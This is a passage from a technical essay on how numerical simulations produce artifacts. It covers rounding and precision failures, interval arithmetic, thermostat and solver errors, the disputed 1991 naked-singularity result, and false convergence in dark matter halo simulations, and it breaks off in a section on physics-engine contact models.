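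In chaotic motion, more digits keep a simulation accurate for only a limited extra time. If small differences grow by a factor of e every second, the 29 extra binary digits of double precision keep a rounding error small for about 20 seconds longer than single precision does. The timestep error has to shrink as well, or it will dominate. *On the periodic solutions of the three-body problem* describes the "clean numerical simulation" method, which reduces both errors by combining a very high-order solver with as many digits as the run requires. The method then checks the result against another run with less numerical noise. In 2017 Li and Liao used it to find 695 families of repeating orbits for three equal masses.

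### When several precisions agree on a wrong answer

In 1988 the mathematician Siegfried Rump published an expression that shows how misleading agreement between precisions can be:

f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b)

with a = 77,617 and b = 33,096. On an IBM mainframe, single, double and extended precision all gave a value beginning 1.1726. The correct value is −0.8274, so even the sign was wrong.

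The two inputs satisfy a² = 5.5b² + 1. Substituting this makes nearly everything cancel, and leaves f = −2 + a/(2b). But a computer that follows the printed formula has to get the −2 by adding two enormous numbers:

−7,917,111,340,668,961,361,101,134,701,524,942,850 (the terms before 5.5b⁸)

+7,917,111,340,668,961,361,101,134,701,524,942,848 (the term 5.5b⁸)

Rounded to 7, 16 or even 36 digits, the two sums have the same size, so they cancel to zero, the −2 is lost, and only a/(2b) = 1.1726 remains. With 37 digits the answer is right. This account rounds each sum only once, whereas a real program rounds at every operation. On most current machines the printed formula gives about −1.2 × 10²¹ in double precision, which is easier to recognize as wrong.

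An agent can guard against this by recording the largest number that appears in the calculation. If that number is 10³⁷ times the size of the result, about 37 digits will cancel, so comparing a 7-digit calculation with a 16-digit one is useless.

Rounding can also send a calculation towards the wrong limit. The computer scientist Jean-Michel Muller devised a sequence that starts with u₀ = 2 and u₁ = −4 and continues with the rule

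uₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/uₙ + 3000/(uₙ·uₙ₋₁)

From these starting values the exact solution is

uₙ = (4·5ⁿ⁺¹ − 3·6ⁿ⁺¹) / (4·5ⁿ − 3·6ⁿ)

which approaches 6. In double precision the sequence behaves very differently:

| n | Exact value | Double precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.274 | 6.274 |
| 14 | 6.116 | 6.120 |
| 16 | 6.078 | 7.235 |
| 17 | 6.064 | 22.06 |
| 18 | 6.053 | 78.58 |
| 20 | 6.036 | 99.90 |

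The general solution of the rule also contains powers of 100. The chosen starting values make their coefficient exactly zero, but the first rounding error makes it slightly nonzero. The powers of 100 then grow about 17 times faster per update than the rest, until they dominate and the sequence approaches 100. In single precision, the sequence departs from the exact solution about seven updates earlier. With a hundred decimal digits, it still departs at roughly the 85th update.

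An agent that compared single and double precision only at n = 30 would see 100 both times. It would need to compare the whole sequence, because the step at which the values depart changes with the number of digits. That shift is a sign that rounding triggered the departure.

Whether 100 is an artifact depends on whether the question is about starting values of exactly 2 and −4 or values near them. It is the wrong limit for the exact values but the right one for almost any pair close to them. Similarly, a pencil balanced perfectly on its point would stand forever under the equations, but any disturbance, whether from rounding or from a draught, makes it fall.

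### Averages over chaotic motion

Rounding can distort even an average over many chaotic paths, which the previous section suggested using instead of a single path. For example, the Bernoulli map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.1, the exact sequence goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, then repeats those four values forever. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each update drops the leading digit and brings in a zero at the other end. The sequence therefore reaches exactly 0 and stays there, at update 27 in single precision and update 55 in double precision. At update 100, the two precisions agree on the same wrong value.

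In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) studied a general version that multiplies by β instead of 2. A number format holds finitely many numbers, so every computed sequence must eventually repeat. They traced all of the roughly one billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 to the cycles they end in, which gave them the averages that an infinitely long simulation from infinitely many random starts would produce. For β = 3/2 there were only ten cycles, and the longest lasted 11,050 updates. For β = 4/3, the computed averages of powers of x were wrong by up to 14%, and nothing in the output suggested a fault.

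Boghosian and colleagues argued that extra precision would not fix this, but their full enumeration covered only single precision. Klöwer and colleagues, including Coveney, later compared 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. For β between 1 and 2, higher precision always brought the computed distribution closer to the exact one. The failure persisted at every precision only when β was an even whole number. The 2019 result therefore holds for those cases and for single precision, but its broader conclusion about extra precision was too pessimistic.

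However, the improvement is not always steady. Ah-Weng and Coveney tested every precision from 1 to 24 binary digits on four chaotic maps, including the logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x). They measured error as the average distance that probability would have to move to match the exact distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The logistic map's long-run error was 0.016 with 23 digits and about six times larger, 0.097, with 24.

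Longer runs could also increase the error. With 24 digits, it fell to about 0.0005 after 95 updates and then rose towards 0.097, as separate sequences rounded to the same number and merged. An agent that lengthened its run to reduce statistical noise would therefore estimate the wrong average more precisely. Ah-Weng and Coveney recommend many shorter runs instead.

These maps are unusually vulnerable because they have only one variable. Klöwer and colleagues also simulated the Lorenz 1996 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere, with 16-bit numbers. The longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps with four variables and about 33 billion with nine. Adding variables improved the averages far more than adding digits did. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) points out that even for several one-variable chaotic maps, the statistics are often reasonable although every computed path is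 periodic. The danger is greatest for a system with few variables that is run for a long time at low precision.

Using a different kind of arithmetic can expose an error that extra digits don't remove. Klöwer and colleagues ran the β = 2 map with numbers stored as logarithms. In this format, subtraction introduces rounding errors that keep adding new digits at the end of the number, so the sequence no longer collapsed to zero. The error fell from 0.5 to 0.05, even with only 16 bits.

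### Interval arithmetic

Comparing two precisions gives evidence about the rounding error, but interval arithmetic can set a limit on it. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after every operation, so the exact result is certain to lie between the final bounds.

With 16 digits, this method puts the first of Rump's two large sums between −7.917111340668962 × 10³⁶ and −7.917111340668961 × 10³⁶, and the second between the same two numbers with positive signs. Their total could be anything from −10²¹ to 10²¹. This interval contains both the right answer and the wrong one, and its width shows that 16 digits are not enough. With 40 digits, it narrows to a very small range around −0.8274.

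The bounds from interval arithmetic can be far too wide. If x lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. The same problem occurs at every update of a simulation. In the spring program, the uncertainty in position feeds into the velocity and the uncertainty in velocity feeds into the position, and interval arithmetic always adds the two. With a timestep of 0.01, the intervals widen by 1% per update. After 10,000 updates, an initial width of 10⁻¹⁶ has become about 10²⁷, although a true initial error of 10⁻¹⁶ would have less than doubled.

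Better versions track tilted or curved regions instead of separate bounds for each variable, and also bound the error from the timestep. Mathematicians use these methods in computer-assisted proofs. But in a long chaotic simulation with many collisions, the bounds usually become useless before the interesting part is over. An agent could still apply the methods to a short stretch around the anomaly, such as a single impact.

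### What a different solver changes

The spring shows how quickly solver substitution can work. Explicit Euler, with a timestep of 0.1, multiplied the energy by 2.7 in ten units of time. Now change one detail of the program, so that it updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position:

new v = v − x·Δt

new x = x + (new v)·Δt

Multiplying this out shows that x² + v² − Δt·x·v never changes. The energy therefore oscillates by about 5% and does not grow. A third method, implicit Euler, computes both changes from the values at the end of the step. It divides the energy by 1 + Δt² at each update and leaves 37% of it after the same time. With the same timestep, the three solvers produce a large energy gain, a large loss and almost no change. The equations are the same in all three, so the differences must come from the solvers. For the spring, one extra run of the same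 length exposes an artifact that took several longer runs to identify by timestep refinement.

Disagreement between solvers does not show which one is right. Implicit Euler would also damp a vibration that the equations do sustain, so an agent that trusted it would reject a correct result. The experimenter still has to refine the timestep in each method and check whether the results approach each other.

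A solver may also enforce the law being tested. For example, a program that rescales all velocities after each update to keep the total energy constant will show perfect energy conservation in any system, including the MuJoCo room in which Yang and colleagues made balls speed up after collisions. Its agreement with the law would therefore not be evidence against the anomaly.

Besides the rule for stepping through time, experimenters can change how they divide space, for instance into particles instead of cells, or describe the same motion in other coordinates. But the new run normally keeps the old equations, starting conditions and material constants, and often the same script for analysing the output. A mistake in any of these will reappear. A new solver also will not help if the program surrounding it causes the problem, as the next case shows.

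### The flying ice cube

Chemists often want to simulate molecules at a fixed temperature. A simple way to do this is to multiply every velocity by a common factor whenever the total kinetic energy is too high or too low. The Berendsen thermostat, a popular gentler version, corrects only part of the difference at each update. With either method, the molecules' internal vibrations can die down while the group as a whole drifts and spins faster and faster, until it resembles a frozen block flying through space. *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations* (2016) credits Harvey and co-workers with the first discussion of this "flying ice cube" and stresses that it is not specific to any software package. The effect breaks equipartition, as long timesteps did in simulated water.

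*Anomalous effects of velocity rescaling algorithms* (Braun, Moosavi and Smit, 2018) traced the effect to a violation of balance, the condition that an update must leave the correct equilibrium distribution unchanged. The rescaling systematically moves kinetic energy from some motions to others.

For example, suppose a molecule's drift has 1 unit of kinetic energy, while its vibration swings between 0 and 2 units as it exchanges kinetic for potential energy. The thermostat's target for total kinetic energy is 2 units. If it acts when the vibration has 2 units of kinetic energy, the total is 3, so it multiplies all kinetic energy by two-thirds. The vibration loses 0.67 and the drift loses 0.33. If it acts when the vibration has no kinetic energy, the total is 1, so it doubles all kinetic energy. The drift gains 1 and the vibration gains nothing. Averaged over the two cases, the total is unchanged,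 but energy has moved from vibration to drift.

A smaller timestep would probably not reveal the problem if the simulation uses a Berendsen thermostat. At each update, the thermostat corrects a fraction h/τ of the difference between the actual and target temperatures, where h is the timestep and τ is a time chosen by the user. Halving h halves the energy moved per update but doubles the number of updates, so the transfer per second stays the same. The anomaly would therefore converge to a non-zero value and pass the refinement test. The outcome is harder to predict with simple rescaling. If the program rescales after a set number of steps, a smaller timestep also makes it rescale more often, which changes the thermostat itself.

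Switching thermostats is a more direct test. Harvey and co-workers proposed giving particles new velocities instead of rescaling the old ones. An agent can also measure the temperature of each type of motion separately, as Asthagiri and Beck did for water. Few users seem to have made such checks. Braun and colleagues found that use of the faulty thermostats was still growing, and that the main result of one highly cited study came entirely from the Berendsen thermostat.

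### The naked singularity of 1991

The best-documented case of a new method reversing a simulated anomaly comes from black hole physics. In Einstein's theory of gravity, enough collapsing matter produces a singularity, where the theory breaks down. Normally an event horizon surrounds the singularity, and no light from inside the horizon can reach a distant observer. In 1969 Roger Penrose proposed the weak cosmic censorship conjecture, which states that such a horizon is always present except in specially arranged cases. A singularity without a horizon is called "naked".

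Kip Thorne's hoop conjecture suggested looking for a naked singularity in the collapse of a long, thin object. Roughly, the conjecture is that a black hole forms only if the mass M fits inside a hoop of circumference 4πM in every direction, in units where mass and length are interchangeable. A long, thin object might not fit, and so might collapse to a singularity without forming a horizon.

In 1991 Stuart Shapiro and Saul Teukolsky simulated the collapse of cigar-shaped clouds of particles that interact only through gravity. The clouds had an eccentricity of 0.9, so they were a little over twice as long as they were wide. A compact cloud, with half-length b = 2M, became a black hole. In a larger one, with b = 10M, the curvature of spacetime rose sharply just beyond the two ends of the cloud, and the program could not continue. Shapiro and Teukolsky found no horizon up to that point and took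 this as evidence of a naked singularity, which The New York Times reported under the headline "Computer defies Einstein's theory".

The run could not settle the question because an event horizon depends on the whole future. One has to follow the simulation until the collapse is over to know whether light ever escapes from a point. Programs instead look for an apparent horizon, a surface from which even outward-directed light fails to spread out, because they can find one at a single moment. But relativity has no universal clock, so a program has to choose how to slice spacetime into moments. Wald (1997), in *Gravitational Collapse and Cosmic Censorship*, pointed out that even an ordinary black hole can be sliced so that the slices come arbitrarily close to the singularity without containing the trapped surfaces that would reveal the black hole. Wald suggested that other slices, covering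 more of the spacetime, might reveal a horizon in the 1991 case too.

For years, finer calculations did not settle the question. Yoo, Harada and Okawa (2016), in *3D Simulation of Spindle Gravitational Collapse of a Collisionless Particle System*, repeated the b = 10M case with a million particles and without forcing the cloud to stay symmetrical about its axis. They used the same type of time slice as Shapiro and Teukolsky. The peak curvature rose as the grid became finer, apparently without limit, and they found no horizon. They concluded that their results supported a naked singularity. But their program kept running past the peak, and the curvature was highest inside the matter, not beyond its ends. They also noted that a black hole of this mass would have a radius of only about three grid cells, too few for their program to detect it reliably.

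In *Cosmic Censorship Upheld in Spheroidal Collapse of Collisionless Matter*, East (2019) changed both the slicing and the spatial coordinates. The main runs used 1.6 million particles, with cells as small as 0.02M in the b = 10M case, about eight times finer than those of Yoo and colleagues. East repeated this case at three resolutions. The curvature again rose sharply at around the same time, and its peak again grew with resolution. But the peak always lay inside the matter and followed the density. East identified it as a caustic, a place where many particle paths cross, like the bright lines of light at the bottom of a cup. Caustics can form without strong gravity, and physicists do not count them as violations of cosmic censorship.

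East's program continued through the caustic. An apparent horizon appeared at about 30M, and the black hole then swallowed all the matter. For every cloud East studied, the final mass of the black hole matched the original mass minus the energy of the emitted gravitational waves to better than 0.2%. The method converged at close to second order at the beginning and end of the run, but only at about first order around the caustic. An agent that judged the simulation by its order of accuracy around the caustic might have rejected the run that resolved the question.

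East's result shows that the 1991 run found no horizon because it stopped before one formed. But the reversal does not show that the old coordinates alone were to blame, since East also used a different form of Einstein's equations and a much finer grid than Yoo and colleagues. It is also unclear why the 1991 peak lay outside the matter. Yoo and colleagues suspected the exact symmetry of the original program, but East's program imposed the same symmetry and put the peak inside.

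A recent independent calculation by Wu and Most (2026), in *Numerical-Relativity Particle-in-Cell Simulations*, supports this. They simulated the same cloud in three dimensions with a new program and another choice of slicing and coordinates, and found an apparent horizon by a time of 32M. They varied the smallest cell size from M/32 to M/128 and the number of particles from half a million to eight million. The peak curvature kept rising across these tests, so they assign it no final value. The time at which the horizon appeared varied by less than 0.1M, so refinement could settle whether a black hole forms, though not how high the curvature goes. *Challenging the hoop conjecture with spinning pancakes and baguettes* (2026) also accepts East's conclusion that no naked singularity appears.

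In all these runs of the b = 10M cloud, every particle started at rest. Ames, Andréasson and Rinne (2023), in *On the Hoop conjecture and the weak cosmic censorship conjecture*, object that this makes the matter behave like dust, an exceptional case in which particles can arrive at the same place at the same time and produce infinite density even under Newton's gravity. They gave the particles a spread of initial velocities and used different, even more elongated clouds that were compact enough to collapse. A horizon formed in every case. With the spread they chose, a cloud as large as b = 10M would have dispersed instead of collapsing.

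## Can a simulation converge on a wrong answer?

East's longer run overturned the 1991 claim of a naked singularity, but some wrong results persist even with a smaller timestep, a finer grid and more digits of precision. In such cases, the runs converge on a value that does not solve the governing equations.

### A front that never moves

Burgers' equation is about the simplest equation that produces shock waves. It describes a quantity u, such as the speed of a stream of particles, that carries itself along at speed u:

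∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x = 0

Fast parts catch up with slower parts ahead of them and form a sudden drop, or front. Suppose u is 1 everywhere to the left of some point and 0 everywhere to the right. A natural program divides the line into cells of width Δx and compares each cell with its neighbour on the side the flow comes from. If that neighbour has the value w, the update is

new u = u − (Δt/Δx)·u·(u − w)

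To the left of the front, u equals w, so nothing changes. In the first cell to the right, u is 0, and the change is multiplied by u, so it is also 0. The front therefore never moves, whatever the timestep, cell width or precision.

The true front moves at speed 1/2. This follows from the equation's conservation form, ∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0, which means that the total of u in any stretch changes only by what flows through the ends, at a rate of u²/2. Half a unit flows in from the left per unit of time and nothing flows out on the right, so the total grows by half a unit per unit of time, which is possible only if the front advances at speed 1/2.

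An agent that monitored the total would find half a unit of u entering the line per unit of time and disappearing. This looks like a broken conservation law, and refinement would seem to confirm it. The missing amount is the same in every run, so the grid convergence index is zero and the error band has no width, even though the answer is wrong. The only warning sign is that the observed order of accuracy can't be calculated, because the formula divides zero by zero. A better time-stepping method would not help, since every rate of change it evaluates is zero.

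A conservative scheme exposes the error. It calculates the flow through each boundary between cells, so that whatever leaves one cell enters the next:

new u = u − (Δt/Δx)·(u²/2 − w²/2)

With Δt equal to Δx, the first three cells to the right of the front fill up as follows:

| Updates | First cell | Second cell | Third cell | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
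| 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 1.5 |

The front is slightly smeared, but the total grows at exactly the right rate.

A front that moves at slightly the wrong speed is harder to notice than a frozen one. Suppose u drops from 2 to 1, so that the true speed is 1.5. If the timestep is much shorter than the time the flow takes to cross a cell, the non-conservative program changes ln u in each cell by −(Δt/Δx)·(u − w). These changes cancel between neighbours, so the program conserves the total of ln u instead of the total of u. Its front moves at (2 − 1)/(ln 2 − ln 1), or 1.443. As the cells and timesteps get finer, the speed converges on this value, which is 4% too low. For smooth flow the two conservation laws are equivalent, because dividing Burgers' equation by u gives the equation for ln u. They differ only at a jump, so an experimenter simulating one has to know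 which quantity the physical system conserves.

In 1994, Thomas Hou and Philippe LeFloch showed that, for conservation laws with a single unknown, non-conservative schemes converge to the solution of a different equation, which has an extra source term concentrated at the shocks. The error can be small at first, and so hard to detect, but it generally grows with time. They also showed that correcting the schemes near the shocks is enough to make them converge to the right solution.

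Conservation alone does not guarantee the right answer. Suppose u steps up from −1 to 1. The exact solution spreads into a widening ramp, but some conservative schemes leave the step unchanged because u²/2 is the same on both sides. The total of u is then correct, but the total of u²/2, which serves as the energy here, is wrong. Energy flows out through the ends at a rate of two-thirds per unit of time, yet the total inside stays constant, so the program must be creating energy at the step. An agent would miss the error if it checked only the total of u, and might report a new source of energy if it checked only the total of u²/2.

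### Ghosts in a growth equation

The population equation used earlier, in which u grows at the rate u(1 − u) and levels off at 1, gave false cycles under Euler's method until the step fell below 2. With the central difference method, there is no such threshold:

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ₋₁ + 2h·uₙ(1 − uₙ)

This method is second-order, so over a short run it is more accurate than Euler's. Near the resting value, write uₙ as 1 + eₙ. For small departures, the rule becomes

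eₙ₊₁ = eₙ₋₁ − 2h·eₙ

One solution of this rule shrinks at each update, as the exact departure does. The other changes sign at each update and grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) + h. Over a time t, this false oscillation grows by a factor of roughly e^t, however small the step h is.

A smaller step reduces only the oscillation's initial size. If one Euler step supplies the second starting value, that size is proportional to h². Halving the step then divides it by four, so the oscillation becomes large ln 4, or about 1.4, time units later. A delay of 10 units requires steps about 150 times smaller. Even if the oscillation starts from a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶, it becomes large after about 37 units.

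The even-numbered and odd-numbered values then separate. For small steps, one set climbs to about 1.5 and the other falls to about −0.5, although the exact population is never negative. Both sets then return close to zero, and growth can begin again. Masaya Yamaguti and Shigehiro Ushiki described such "ghost" solutions in 1981, and Ushiki showed in 1982 that the method behaves chaotically at every step size.

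For any fixed finishing time, small enough steps give the right answer, so the method converges in the textbook sense. However, an agent might claim that the population eventually crashes, and support this by showing that the height of the swings settles at 1.5 as the step shrinks. The time of the first crash would be a better quantity to check, because it keeps getting later as the step shrinks. Switching to Euler's method with a step of 0.1 would remove the crash at once.

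### Refinement along a single path

Many simulations have several accuracy settings, and experimenters often link them so that they change together. Refinement then tests only one sequence of combinations, and results can look stable along that sequence while still being far from the correct answer.

Astronomers met this problem in simulations of dark matter. Dark matter gathers in large haloes, which contain smaller clumps that have fallen in. The halo's tides, the differences in its gravitational pull across a clump, strip matter from the clump's outer parts. A simulation represents this matter with heavy particles, so its accuracy depends on the number of particles and the softening length, the distance below which the program weakens gravity.

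*Dark Matter Substructure in Numerical Simulations* (van den Bosch and Ogiya, 2018) cites figures showing that about 65% of the simulated clumps that joined a host nearly eight billion years ago are gone by the present. Simulations at different resolutions nevertheless produce matching numbers of surviving clumps of each mass, down to about 50 to 100 particles per clump. *The tidal evolution of dark matter substructure* (2021) notes that simulations have passed this convergence test repeatedly, but warns that passing it does not make them physically correct. The agreement between resolutions had made it tempting to conclude that tides really do destroy the clumps.

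To test this, van den Bosch and Ogiya simulated single clumps orbiting a host a thousand times heavier, which they represented by a fixed formula. They ran over 200 simulations of a circular orbit at a tenth of the host's radius, varying the number of particles and the softening length. With a million particles and a softening length of 0.1 times the clump's scale radius, the clump broke up after about 5 billion years. With a softening length of 0.03, it lasted about 9 billion years. With 0.003, a bound remnant remained after 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, and its average mass agreed well with that in a reference run of ten million particles.

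The large softening length makes the clump's gravity too weak at its centre, so tides remove too much of its matter. Using more particles with the same softening length reduces the random noise but hardly affects this error. A shorter timestep does not remove it either, because the timestep was already small enough. Van den Bosch and Ogiya also got nearly identical results from two programs with different time-stepping methods and force calculations when they ran both with the same settings.

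In practice, the softening length usually shrinks as the particle number grows. For the Millennium simulation, a well-known large simulation of the universe, van den Bosch and Ogiya express the relation between the softening length ε, the scale radius r and the particle number N as

ε/r = 0.037·(N/100,000)^(−0.43)

Using ten times as many particles therefore reduces the softening length by a factor of only 2.7. A clump with a million particles would have a softening length of 0.014, and it would need about 34 million to reach 0.003. As particles are added and the softening follows the formula, results change so slowly that they can appear to have converged while the clumps are still breaking up artificially. But on an orbit twice as far out, 100,000 particles and the usual softening are enough.

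The customary scaling resembles a rule from tests on isolated haloes, where too little softening also causes trouble. Van den Bosch and Ogiya therefore expected a short softening length to shorten a clump's life, but clumps in a tidal field survived longer, so the setting tuned on isolated haloes was wrong for them.

Particle noise adds a second error. If a clump loses slightly too much matter, the remainder expands, tides can reach further into it, and it tends to lose too much again. In ten runs with 30,000 particles that differed only in the particles' random starting positions and velocities, some clumps broke up within 14 billion years and others lasted more than 60 billion. An agent that ran each setting only once could mistake this scatter for an effect of the setting it changed.

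### The dispute over vanishing clumps

*Why artificial disruption is not a concern for current cosmological simulations* (He, Han and Li, 2024) argues that artificial destruction does not seriously affect current simulations. It examined 3,095 clumps in the Aquarius simulations of six haloes about the size of the Milky Way's. Of the clumps that fell into the main halo directly, 83% survived, compared with only 28% of those that arrived inside another clump. Separate calculations confirmed that the second group should lose mass extremely quickly, so any remnants too small for the simulation to follow would add almost nothing to the count except at the lowest masses.

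Chiang, van den Bosch and Schive (2025), in *Universal numerical convergence criteria for subhalo tidal evolution*, largely accept this explanation for Aquarius but reject the broader conclusion. In Aquarius, He and colleagues had selected clumps with 10,000 to 100,000 particles, and the softening length was 66 parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). Most clumps in typical large simulations have fewer than 10,000 particles. The smallest cells in the Bolshoi simulation, which limit how finely it resolves forces much as softening does, are more than 20 times larger than the Aquarius softening length.

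Chiang and colleagues propose testing whether the radius within which each clump can hold its matter against the tides always spans at least 20 cells or softening lengths. About half the Bolshoi clumps with more than 50 particles fail. The number of clumps can still look stable because noise keeps some above the detection limit when they should have fallen below it, while destroying others. They therefore recommend checking convergence only among clumps that pass the test. The two groups' results are compatible if one group's "current simulations" means Aquarius and the other's means Bolshoi. For Bolshoi, the evidence favours Chiang and colleagues.

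The effect on the total number of clumps is smaller than researchers once feared. *The tidal evolution of dark matter substructure* allowed that simulations might be missing up to half of them, but Chiang and colleagues cite the same work for a loss of 10 to 20%. Correcting the loss would raise the count and enlarge the surplus of small satellites that Smeenk and Gallagher discuss, so this artifact cannot explain that surplus.

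Near the centres of galaxy clusters the mismatch is reversed, and simulations produce too few clumps to explain how the clusters bend light. *New Cold Dark Matter Crisis Revealed by Multiscale Cluster Lensing* (2026) corrects for the artificial destruction of clumps by raising the simulated count in the inner half of the cluster by 12 to 30%. A discrepancy of 5 to 40 standard deviations remains close to the centre, so this artifact does not account for the anomaly.

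Applying the new test to more realistic simulations has proved difficult. *Hidden Disruption in Milky Way-like Satellite Galaxy Populations* (2026) considered keeping only the satellites that met the resolution criteria. These were mainly massive satellites on wide orbits that had lost few of their stars, so the filter would have removed the objects needed to study how stripping changes a satellite. The test also does not show how large the error is in a satellite that fails it. *The Impact of Simulation Resolution on Dwarf Galaxy Stellar Stream Populations* (2026) adds that the 2018 criteria came from simulations of dark matter alone, and that nobody knows whether including gas and stars would make them stricter or looser. *Dynamical evolution of dark matter subhaloes in the Milky Way* (2026) avoids the problem by simulating single clumps at high resolution, as van den Bosch and Ogiya did.

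### When the artifact is stable

A related dispute concerns the centres of the haloes. Simulations usually produce the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) profile, in which density near the centre is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance from the centre. Density therefore rises without limit towards the centre, forming a "cusp". Observations of many galaxies suggest a flatter "core". The difference could point to missing physics, such as the effect of gas, or to an unexpected property of dark matter, so it matters whether the simulated cusp is a numerical artefact.

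Baushev (2013), in *The real and apparent convergence of N-body simulations*, argues that the central density cusp in simulated dark matter halos could be an artifact. Each simulated particle may have a millionth of the halo's mass, while a real dark matter particle has less than 10⁻⁶⁰ of it. Simulated particles therefore noticeably deflect each other as they pass, unlike real ones. The relaxation time τ is roughly how long these artificial collisions take to change a particle's speed by an amount comparable to the speed itself.

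Suppose the density near the centre is proportional to 1/r^β. Baushev calculates that collisions push particles inwards if β is below 1 and outwards if it is above 1. Either way, the profile moves towards β = 1, on a timescale of

(2 − β)² / (2·(3 − β)·|1 − β|) × τ

| β | Timescale | Effect of collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (flat core) | 0.67 τ | Steepen the centre |
| 0.5 | 0.90 τ | Steepen the centre |
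| 0.9 | 2.9 τ | Steepen the centre slowly |
| 1 | No limit | No net flow of particles |
| 1.5 | 0.17 τ | Flatten the centre |

Collisions could therefore create a 1/r cusp within about one relaxation time and then leave it nearly unchanged. Baushev estimates that slower heat flow smears out the cusp only after about 60τ. In between, an experimenter who varied the run length or the numerical settings would see a stable profile and mistake it for convergence.

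Many researchers decide how close to the centre they can trust a simulation using a criterion from Power, Navarro and colleagues (2003), *The Inner Structure of ΛCDM Halos I*. They varied the timestep, softening, force accuracy and particle number, and looked for the region where the mass profile stopped changing. They accepted radii where the relaxation time τ is at least 0.6 times the age of the universe. According to Baushev, collisions have already had time to shape the profile at the inner edge of that region, so the simulation can be trusted only where τ is much longer than the age of the universe.

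The calculation is rough because it replaces the full range of particle speeds and orbits with averages. A more detailed treatment that Baushev cites gives a slope of 4/3 instead of 1. Baushev offers the calculation as an estimate and calls for simulations to test it.

The convergence studies provide evidence that collisions are not the main cause of the cusp. If they were, simulations with fewer particles should have denser centres, because strong deflections are more frequent in them. Power and colleagues report that poor resolution generally makes the centre less dense, although it can sometimes produce a false cusp.

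Ludlow, Schaye and Bower (2019), in *Numerical convergence of simulations of galaxy formation*, simulated the same region of the universe with 188³, 376³ and 752³ particles. The typical speed of a circular orbit, which depends on the mass inside it, agreed to within about 10% wherever the relaxation time was at least 0.177 times the age of the universe. This agreement alone doesn't answer Baushev's objection, because a collisional cusp would also look stable. But the finest simulation has 64 times as many particles as the coarsest, and relaxation time grows almost in proportion to particle number. At the smallest radius where the coarsest simulation meets the criterion, the relaxation time in the finest is therefore several times the age of the universe, and the two simulations agree there even though collisions should have little effect in the finest.

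For the coarsest simulation, that radius is about 3,300 parsecs, well inside the region where a halo like the Milky Way's should approach a 1/r profile. So collisions do not seem necessary to produce the profile at that distance. Closer in, where even the finest simulation has a short relaxation time, Baushev's objection still applies.

Researchers still use the criterion that Baushev criticised. *Cosmological Zoom-In Simulations of Milky Way Host Mass Dark Matter Halos* (2024) applies it and describes collisions as turning a cusp into a core, the opposite of what Baushev proposed. That description does not refute Baushev's argument, which also predicts a core after tens of relaxation times. A better test would start with a core and check whether a cusp forms within the first few relaxation times.

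More recent work examines how real processes shape the centre. *The cusp-halo relation* (2025) finds that the NFW formula must be modified for haloes that keep a "prompt cusp", a dense centre from their earliest collapse. *Buried but not destroyed* (2025) describes the NFW profile as an attractor that haloes can reach through several physical processes, including mergers. It also finds that artificial fragments, small clumps created by simulation error, can drive a halo towards a similar profile. The final profile is therefore poor evidence of what produced it, whether or not Baushev is right about collisions.

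### Looking for particular errors

In 2020, the philosopher Marie Gueguen used dark matter haloes to argue that robustness is not enough to show that a simulated result is real. A result is robust if it persists when researchers change the simulation, but an artifact can also persist if the changes leave its cause in place.

Smeenk and Gallagher agree that robustness is necessary but not sufficient. They note that a simulation tuned to match observations may succeed because several errors cancel, and may then fail in a new setting. Exact solutions and independent experimental data can expose such errors, but researchers often turn to simulation because they have neither. Smeenk and Gallagher instead propose eliminative reasoning, in which researchers list the ways a simulation could be wrong, then isolate each one and rule it out or reduce it.

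Van den Bosch and Ogiya's programs speed up the calculation by treating distant particles as groups. Making the grouping finer did not change what happened to the clump. They also suspected that the clump was out of balance at the start, so they let it settle alone for 10 billion years before exposing it to tides. This had almost no effect. However, a common shortcut for choosing the particles' starting velocities made clumps break up too early. An earlier group had reported this after comparing single clumps of 100,000 particles, where noise alone could have produced the difference. Van den Bosch and Ogiya confirmed it by doing ten runs with the shortcut and ten without it.

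Researchers can eliminate only the errors they think to list. Van den Bosch and Ogiya's simulated host could not respond to the clump and contained no gas or stars, so their tests could not rule out errors that depend on the host's response or on gas or stars. They also had no exact solution to compare with, so they had to judge their reference run by convergence, although they varied particle number and softening separately.

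An agent can eliminate explanations more efficiently by looking for a side effect that only an artifact would have. Baushev suggests such a test for halo centres. Once a halo has settled, slow physical changes shift the energies of particles on similar orbits in the same way, while artificial collisions change each particle's energy at random, with a spread that grows as the square root of time. The program can record these energies as it runs, so the test can reveal collisions even when the density profile is perfectly stable.

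## What does replication in another physics engine show?

Rebuilding an experiment in a separately written physics engine can expose errors nobody suspected, because it changes many things at once: the code that finds touching surfaces, the contact model (the rule for the forces between touching bodies), the solver and the default settings. An anomaly that disappears in the new engine must depend on at least one of these differences. Finding out which one, and which engine was wrong, takes further work.

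### How four engines treat contact

Engines differ most in how they simplify contact between rigid bodies. Ideally, the bodies push each other apart just hard enough to prevent overlap, and friction can take any value up to the friction coefficient μ times that force. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) surveys how engines loosen these rules.

Drake, an engine built for robotics, calculates the contact force from the overlap, as a spring would. In the version that *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* describes, an overlap δ that is growing at speed s produces

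force = k·(1 + b·s)·δ

where k is the stiffness, b controls how much energy an impact loses, and the force can push but never pull. With k at 10,800 newtons per metre, a 0.37 kg cube resting on one contact point would sink by about a third of a millimetre.

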